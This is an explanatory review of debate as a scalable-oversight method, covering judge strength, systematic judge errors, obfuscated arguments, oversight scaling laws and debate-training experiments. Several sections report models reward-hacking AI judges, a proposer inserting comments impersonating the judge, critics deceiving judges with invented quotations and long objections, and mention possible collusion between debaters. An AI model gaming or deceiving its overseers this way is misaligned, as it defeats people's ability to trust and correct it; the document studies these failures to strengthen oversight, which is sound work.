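A judge with enough ability may still lack time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits (zeros and ones) a judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

Their main method is cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues discuss in *Writeup*, their account of OpenAI's 2019 research on questioning experts. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation. Bob either accepts all the results or points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge looks only at the step Bob points to.

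If the computation has *s* elementary steps, each with two inputs, the judge needs to read at most

log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3

bits. The logarithm is the length of Bob's message saying where to look, and the other three bits are Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. For a computation with about a million steps, the total is 23 bits. Alice has to write about a million results, but the judge ignores almost all of them. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit to the judge's reading.

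If the answer depends on every one of *n* input bits, the judge has to read at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits, or about 20 for a million input bits, because a judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each one based on what it has already read, can reach a verdict that depends on at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently settle. Choosing at random what to read doesn't help the judge with the hardest of these problems.

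The result suggests that debate requires little human time, but it assumes a judge who never misreads anything. If the judge has a 1% chance of misreading each of the 23 bits, and any misreading spoils the verdict, then the verdict is safe only 79% of the time. With a misreading rate of 0.1%, it is safe 98% of the time.

### Mistakes at the last step

The same limit applies to the prime debate. If the judge gets the last check right 90% of the time, the verdict is right at most 90% of the time when the debaters play perfectly. Stronger debaters can't raise that figure, because every line of argument ends in the same kind of check.

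If the mistakes are random, however, voting can remove most of them. When five judges each err independently 10% of the time, their majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases. Even if each judge errs 40% of the time, the majority of 101 judges is wrong in only about 2% of cases. With purely random mistakes, a judge therefore only has to be better than a coin toss, though many judges are needed if each is close to that minimum.

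Systematic mistakes are different because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards them. Suppose a judge can classify every number below 128 correctly except 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. There are 31 primes below 128, but Alice claims there are 32. In each of the seven rounds, she adds the extra prime to her count for the half that contains 91. Bob has to pick that half each time because it contains the false count, until only 91 is left. The judge then declares 91 prime, and Alice wins.

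This judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers, or more than 99% of them, but loses to Alice every time. Asking it again, or asking any number of other judges who make the same mistake, gives the same answer. If tested on random numbers, the judge would probably appear well above the required strength. Its success against a skilled liar depends on the worst mistake the liar can steer it towards.

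A liar can fool a judge without knowing exactly where the judge is weak. If a judge reliably gets 10% of possible final steps wrong, and a liar can choose among 20 unrelated places to end the debate, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will fool the judge. Having the judge vote repeatedly wouldn't change that chance, because it would make the same errors each time.

Experiments with assigned answers provide little evidence about this danger. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended fixed statements, so the results measure judges' average performance, not their performance against claims an adversary might choose. They refer to work by Voudouris and colleagues on the worst case.

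AI judges seem to make systematic mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reviews studies in which their errors depended on the order of the answers and the wording of the instructions. It also warns that AI judges share training data and model families, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), researchers took cases in which an automated judge called Jev had been confidently wrong and gave them to a panel of language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Voting didn't remove the error in most of these cases, as the panel's median verdict repeated Jev's mistake in 82 of 83. Because the cases were selected for Jev's mistakes, the figure doesn't show how often such panels are wrong overall, and some of the reference labels may be mistaken.

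One possible safeguard is a protocol that reports uncertainty when a debate leads to questions very unlike those people usually answer correctly. This would help little if debates about hard subjects nearly always led to such questions.

### Making the last step smaller

The judge who thinks 91 is prime could correct the mistake if Bob were allowed to add that 7 × 13 = 91. Multiplying two small numbers is easier than testing whether a number is prime, and the judge may be able to do it reliably. The minimum strength a judge needs therefore depends on both the problem and how far the debaters can break it down.

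An experiment in *Theoria* (2026) supports this with a single model. GPT-5.5 with web search looked for errors planted in 95 proofs from 15 fields. It judged each proof as a whole in one condition and one step at a time in the other, comparing the state of the argument before and after each step.

| Planted error | Whole proof | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 20 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
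| Invented citation | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| All | 79 of 95 | 90 of 95 |

The model was equally capable in both conditions but caught significantly more errors when it checked one step at a time (p = 0.0017). Most of the improvement came from catching hidden premises, which are easy to overlook in a long argument. The model did not improve on arithmetic errors, nearly all of which it already caught. The step-by-step version also used judges specialised in different kinds of step, so smaller steps may not account for the whole difference. The test also had no opponent choosing errors to exploit the model's weaknesses.

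Smaller steps usually mean more steps, and each is another chance for a mistake. Zhang and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a person who questions a single AI and can make errors while checking its answers. The person accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails.

Checks that expose more false claims lower the strength required of the judge. Suppose each check exposes a false claim at least half the time, even allowing for the judge's mistakes. Five checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about 3%. But a mistake in any of the five can also lead the judge to reject a true claim. For a true claim to pass 90% of the time, the judge has to carry out each check correctly about 98% of the time, assuming the AI always answers adequately. If each check exposed 90% of false claims, two checks would reduce false acceptances to 1%, and the judge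 would need to carry out each check correctly only about 95% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can meet targets for both kinds of error when one large check, with the same total effort, can't. In their example, a person verifies the product of two tables of numbers with five randomised checks instead of multiplying the tables out. They assumed the difficulty of each task, and their simulations included no people, so it remains unknown how reliable people would be.

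Their scheduling example also shows how an opponent can help. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a conference timetable contains a conflict. If the timetable violates one of its 50 requirements, checking one at random has only a 2% chance of finding the problem. In a debate, an opponent who has found the conflict can point to it, and the organiser can then compare the two conflicting entries with no more skill than a random check would take.

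Even so, a correct objection helps only if the judge can use it. Kenton and colleagues' strongest judge was as capable as the debaters, but by the theory's standard it fell short of the minimum strength on the logic puzzles where it failed to act on correct objections.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

In the prime debate, Bob always knows which half contains the lie, because the theorem assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated.

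Suppose Alice presents a 100-step argument with one false step, and neither she nor Bob can tell which step it is. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong. If he challenges a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the step is sound, in which case the judge checks it correctly and Alice wins.

Even a judge who checks individual steps perfectly would not solve this problem. The judge could reject every long argument that the opponent calls wrong, but a sound argument with 100 steps would look the same, so honest debaters would lose too. Obfuscated arguments are therefore a second way for debate to fail, and they can mislead even a judge who is far above the threshold for judging the last step.

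In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a response called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, so he doesn't have to identify the false one. Alice then picks a smaller claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim.

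In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being sound. Alice doesn't know which step is false, so she can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong.

The method's guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the parts must not change the overall answer. A chain of 100 steps is not stable, because raising Bob's estimate for each step from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance that the whole argument is sound from 37% to 90%. Alice therefore needs a stable argument to win when she is right, perhaps one with several independent lines of evidence, and she must know how to answer questions about its parts. It is an open question how many important problems have arguments like that.

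Prover-estimator debate makes the honest debater's job easier, but it still needs a reliable judge. The plan in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees that training explores enough of the AI's possible behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute has based a research agenda on the gaps in this plan.

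There is disagreement about whether people can close such gaps in time. Irving, now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, debated scalable oversight in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky opening with the claim that aligning superhuman AI is probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim covers much more than the ability of individual judges, since an institution using debate would also have to choose the judges, design the protocol and notice when it was failing.

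### Ratings for judges and debaters

Proofs can show that an idealised judge has a threshold, but they can't locate it for an actual model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead measured how well models of different ability perform as overseers. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Each model gets a separate Elo rating for each role. If the Guard's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

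1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the Guard a 91% chance. The difference in Elo is proportional to the log-odds of winning.

Engels and colleagues measure a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expect a model's rating in a particular game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise linearly as its general ability improves, and flatten again when further improvement no longer helps.

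The researchers tested this shape by having models write programs to play a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Ratings were flat among weak models, rose among stronger ones, and levelled off once models found this strategy. The weaker models fitted the pattern less well, possibly because Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like.

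In the debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. The debaters take turns for three rounds, and the judge can't see the source article, if there is one.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, a judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed about the same. The pattern was similar on QuALITY's stories and PrOntoQA's logic puzzles, but both ratings were mostly flat on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' rating to stay constant because debate is adversarial, so a more capable model can argue better for both the wrong answer and the right one. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive debaters even improved the accuracy of judges who could not see the story.

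The ratings include what judges could have done alone, so the rising line for judges is not evidence that stronger judges gain more from debate. The QuALITY result is more informative because the story is hidden from the judge, and it agrees with what Khan and colleagues found with three judges.

Engels and colleagues also estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's. The estimate is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game called Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The debate figure is less than 2 percentage points better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so debate's higher success rate doesn't show that it is much safer.

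The estimate extrapolates from the fitted lines and ignores the flat parts of the curve. It also allows for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 64%.

Nesting helps only if narrowing the gap makes the first judge's task easier. If the debaters' rating were exactly constant, a slightly stronger model would be just as hard for the first judge in the chain to oversee as a much stronger one, and each additional link could only reduce the chance of success.

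### Whether level or gap matters

The fitted lines also suggest what happens when judges and debaters improve together. If the slopes of their lines are *m*<sub>G</sub> and *m*<sub>H</sub>, raising everyone's general rating by *d* points changes the judge's lead by

(*m*<sub>G</sub> − *m*<sub>H</sub>)*d*

For debate, *m*<sub>H</sub> is close to zero, so the judge's lead grows even though the gap in general ability stays the same. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time and its debate rating rises by half a point for every point of general ability. If the judge and the debaters all improve by 200 points, the judge's lead grows by 100 points and its accuracy rises to 73%.

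If only the debaters improve, the gap between them and the judge widens, but the judge does about as well as before. A wider gap lowers accuracy mainly when it comes from a weaker judge, so by this account the judge's ability matters much more than the gap. The complexity theorem implies something similar, because its judge stays the same while the debaters have unlimited power. That would be good news for human judges, who can't improve as fast as AI, if people are already above the threshold for the questions that matter.

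However, a wider gap could do harm if liars exploit the judge's systematic mistakes. If a judge consistently gets 10% of final steps wrong, a liar who can reach five different endings has a 41% chance of finding one the judge gets wrong, and a liar who can reach 20 has an 88% chance. More capable debaters might find more of these endings or write arguments whose flaws are harder to locate. The honest debater also improves, and may get better at breaking a confusing step into simpler ones. The effect of the gap depends on which of these abilities grows faster, which can't be determined from the theorem or the ratings.

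Engels and colleagues' experiments give only limited evidence about determined liars. The models argued for wrong answers because they were instructed to, so the nearly constant rating comes from debaters that had not learned to exploit a particular judge's mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that models trained to behave adversarially would be a more realistic test. Their debate game also assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, although advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge.

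## Training against weak and strong judges

When developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards, debaters can learn the judge's mistakes. The debaters in Engels and colleagues' experiments had no chance to do this.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces the people who score answers in RLHF. If the judge consistently overrates some kind of wrong answer, the model learns to give that kind more often. The score then keeps rising while the answers fail to improve or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

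Suppose a judge always falls for a certain trick, and 1% of a model's answers use it. On a fixed set of answers, the trick lowers the judge's accuracy by 1 percentage point. But if each stage of training doubles the odds that the model uses the trick, more than half of its answers will use it after seven stages, even though the judge hasn't changed. Tests on finished transcripts, such as those by Kenton and colleagues (2024), can't measure this effect of training. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges and found that models exploited one of them in more training runs, even though it was more accurate on fixed answers.

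### Weaker judges without a critic

Judge strength matters in training even without a debate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school arithmetic, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and three judges from the same family. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start of training.

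| Judge's size (parameters) | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at the start | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 44.9% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 26.5% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16.1% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The difference between the weakest and strongest judge grew from 29 points to 52 as training went on. Even the strongest judge made obvious mistakes. It accepted a solution in which a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. That model gained about 5 points of accuracy when Wang rewarded right answers directly, but showed no detectable gain with the 7-billion-parameter judge.

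Wang also asked whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the model matters more. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet training fooled it in about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the larger judge. This suggests the judge's own ability matters more, but Wang had only 12 pairings of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations formally. Size is also an imperfect measure of strength. With the smaller model, a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 76% of wrong answers, far more than the slightly smaller Qwen judge.

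### Adding a critic

Google DeepMind's August 2026 study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can protect a weak judge during training. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both to solve competition mathematics problems as the proposer and, as the critic, to argue that the solutions were wrong. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout training. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor. If six votes favored the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

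In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. A third version rewarded correct answers directly, which shows roughly what training could achieve with perfect verdicts. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems kept out of training. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

The researchers measured the accuracy of the proposer's first answer, because they would discard the critic after training. They also measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts 60 of those 70. The correlation is 0.52 if it also accepts 10 of the 30 wrong solutions, and 0.22 if it accepts 20 of them.

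| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | Falls | Falls steadily |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stays close to the peak | Stable for much longer |
| Right answers | 77.3% | Levels off | No judge |

Without a critic, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, although the judge's scores kept rising. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly and levelled off about 40% of the way through training.

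The researchers say that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, which they calculate from the peaks:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The baseline for this measure is the accuracy of a model trained without a critic. Khan and colleagues' measure of the same name uses the accuracy of the judge working alone, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

Comparing peak accuracy also understates the critic's benefit. Someone training a model on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and would probably keep training past the peak. The DeepMind researchers therefore consider the lasting accuracy more important than the 2-point difference between the peaks.

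However, the two versions differed in more than the critic. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower learning alone might delay reward hacking. The comparison also rests on three runs without a critic and four with one.

The model's behaviour is better evidence that the critic made a difference. Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers did this, and by 60%, almost all did. In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the letters left after lunch. The proposer assumed that the ninth letter is always typed first after lunch, though it might arrive later or be typed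 before lunch. It added remarks from an imaginary judge praising its logic, and the real judge accepted the wrong answer. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training.

With a critic, the proposer did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to be honest.

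### A weaker judge and one more round

The DeepMind researchers expected a judge that can't solve the problems to rely more on the debate and therefore benefit more from extra rounds. To test this, they weakened Flash Lite by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. They trained the proposer against this judge with no critic, with one critique, and with a critique followed by the proposer's rebuttal.

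| Judge | No critic | One critique | Critique and rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Flash Lite | The proposer exploits the judge, and accuracy falls after its peak | The judge stays reliable for much longer, and accuracy lasts | No advantage over one critique in preliminary runs |
| Weakened Flash Lite | The proposer exploits the judge sooner | Better than no critic, but the judge is much less reliable than the standard one | Best of the three, with accuracy close to the standard judge's after one critique |

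A rebuttal and a stronger judge are substitutes here. Adding a rebuttal helped the weaker judge but not the stronger, standard judge, and it made the model trained with the weaker judge almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge. The standard judge's reliability was already holding up, so there was less for a rebuttal to fix. Accuracy still had room to improve, since training with the standard judge and one critique peaked about 2.6 points below training on right answers.

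The transcripts suggest why the rebuttal mattered. With only one critique, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the weakened judge often believed the critic. The rebuttal let the proposer answer, and the judge went back to discussing the mathematics. A judge that can work through the solution itself needs the rebuttal less. The rebuttals were also flawed, because the proposer used bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic.

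The first critique helped both judges, but whether it also helped the weaker judge more is less clear. The study gives peak accuracies only for the standard judge, so the two gains can't be compared precisely.

The result also covers a narrow range of judges. Both judges were the same model with the same knowledge, and the researchers did not report a judge stronger than standard Flash Lite. A judge that lacked the mathematics to follow a rebuttal might gain nothing from it, so rebuttals may require a minimum judge strength that lies below the range tested. Elasky and colleagues found that, at test time, speeches after the first critique added little, even with judges that gained a lot from the critique. Rebuttals may matter more in training because the critic has time to learn which false objections work.

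Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a similar pattern in 2026 using selection as a substitute for training. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem and many critiques of each solution, then selected the solutions that a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, rated highest. On ten programming problems, this selection lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic prevented the decline, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further.

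When this judge could reason step by step, the only considerable change was that it became more accurate in the condition without a critic, so the better judge had less to gain from debate. This agrees with the DeepMind result, but it rests on few problems, and in both studies the stronger judge was the same model with reasoning turned on. Rebuttals reduced accuracy on formal proofs in Lean, so they don't always help either.

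The two studies had different results on whether the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment found no significant benefit from selecting the best critiques as well as the best answers, while preliminary DeepMind runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic. Selecting from a few dozen answers puts much less pressure on a critic than full training does. A fixed critic may be enough under mild pressure, but only until the proposer learns what the critic misses.

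### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic rewarded for changing the judge's mind may learn to deceive it. In early DeepMind runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. The team's own account, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, but they also restrict how well a critic can explain a subtle error. The researchers think that without such limits, debate training leads by default to critics exploiting the judge.

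This is a reason to expect that stronger judges and oversight protocols can complement each other as well as substitute for each other. If long speeches couldn't sway a judge, the critic might be able to write as much as an explanation needs. The researchers mention this possibility but did not test it. In their experiments, the protocol had to stay simple enough for the judge, so comparing judges under the same word limit could miss some of the benefit of a stronger judge.

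*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), which found more exploitation. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotive language. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

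The proposer can improve even while the judge gets worse, because training depends on which answers receive more reward on average, not on whether every verdict is right. If a misled judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, most of its rejections may be mistakes, but right solutions are still rewarded three times as often. When the DeepMind team told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge became less reliable, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates. Judge accuracy is therefore an incomplete measure of a protocol used for training.

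Wells and colleagues also used a copy of the debaters' own model as the judge. Debate beat training without a critic when the Llama model judged, but the two methods did not clearly differ with the stronger judge. The critic also took longer to exploit the stronger judge, and did so less severely. This looks like substitution again, but the stronger judge could grade the solutions almost perfectly from the start, which left a critic little to add. The comparison uses one training run per condition.

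According to the DeepMind researchers, the Qwen model had nearly mastered these problems before training, so the experimenters limited its reasoning to make room for improvement. The harder problems in the DeepMind study may therefore be a better test. But the two studies differ in too many ways to say whether word limits alone explain why one critic exploited its judge so much more than the other.

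### Debaters trained on a hidden text

By contrast, Arnesen and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 debaters that were much less capable than the GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge's only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. At each turn, a debater wrote two speeches defending the same answer, and the debate continued separately from each. Training favoured the speech whose debate ended with the judge more confident in that answer.

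The judge became 4 points more accurate as the debaters learned to win, even though no one told the debaters which answers were right. During that training, the debaters' average win rate against other versions rose from 31% to 67%. Consultants also became more persuasive with training, but the judge was no more accurate after hearing trained consultants than untrained ones.

Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before this training. Consultants appeared to quote less, though that change was barely significant, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

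Arnesen and colleagues then used GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge, to rank the debaters. The debaters' win rates under GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for consultants. The debaters had apparently learned to make arguments that work on different judges, while the consultants had learned more about the original judge's weaknesses.

Debate may therefore make a particular judge's mistakes less harmful, at least when the debaters have text to quote. But the researchers trained against only one judge, so the 4-point improvement doesn't show whether a stronger judge would gain more or less. Their judge was also more capable than the debaters, whereas scalable oversight has to work when the judge is less capable.

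### Training the judge

The debate experiments so far in this section kept the judge fixed during training. An alternative is to teach the judge to use debates, which should increase how much it takes from them.

Radhakrishnan's 2023 progress update at Anthropic reports an early test with Claude 2, using QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing the other's. The debaters trained to persuade the judge while the judge trained to predict the right answers from their speeches. A "blind" judge trained on the same questions without any speeches.

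| Stage of training | Judge with debates | Blind judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
| Step 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
| Step 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

These scores come from 500 questions that neither judge saw in training. The blind judge did not improve, so the other judge had probably learned to use the arguments better, not just to guess the answers. Assuming the speeches never misled the judge about answers it knew, its uptake rose from about 59% to 66%. The gain from debate nearly doubled as the judge improved, so judge skill and debate are complements here. More skilled debaters did not strongly affect the judge's accuracy.

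In George's later experiment, GPT-3.5 gained from GPT-4o's debates only after training on debates, which also suggests that training matters. Both experiments changed how well the judge used arguments but barely changed what it knew. That may be why they suggest that debate helps more as judges get stronger, while the DeepMind test suggests that it helps less. Turning off a judge's reasoning makes it worse at solving the problem as well as at assessing the debate, so the debate has more to add.

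The DeepMind researchers found further signs that their judge was limiting how well debate worked. They rewarded a copy of the policy model for grading solutions correctly, and it learned to grade reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the unchanged Flash Lite judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy. A critic can correctly identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge, as happened with the logic puzzles in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

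Training a judge usually requires known correct answers, which are missing where oversight matters most. Arnesen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts, which made it more accurate and its confidence more reliable. But a judge that learns from people may also learn their mistakes. Judges fine-tuned on answers from one generation of models struggle with answers from newer, stronger models, so developers might have to retrain the judge as the debaters improve.

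A better judge doesn't remove the incentive to exploit it, either. The DeepMind team suspects that a model trained hard enough will find flaws in any fixed source of rewards, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. Radhakrishnan proposed a test that would address both problems: train a judge on subjects with known answers, freeze it, and then train debaters against it on a new subject. If the judge's accuracy rose as the debaters improved, its skill at judging would have carried over to questions it had never learned to answer.
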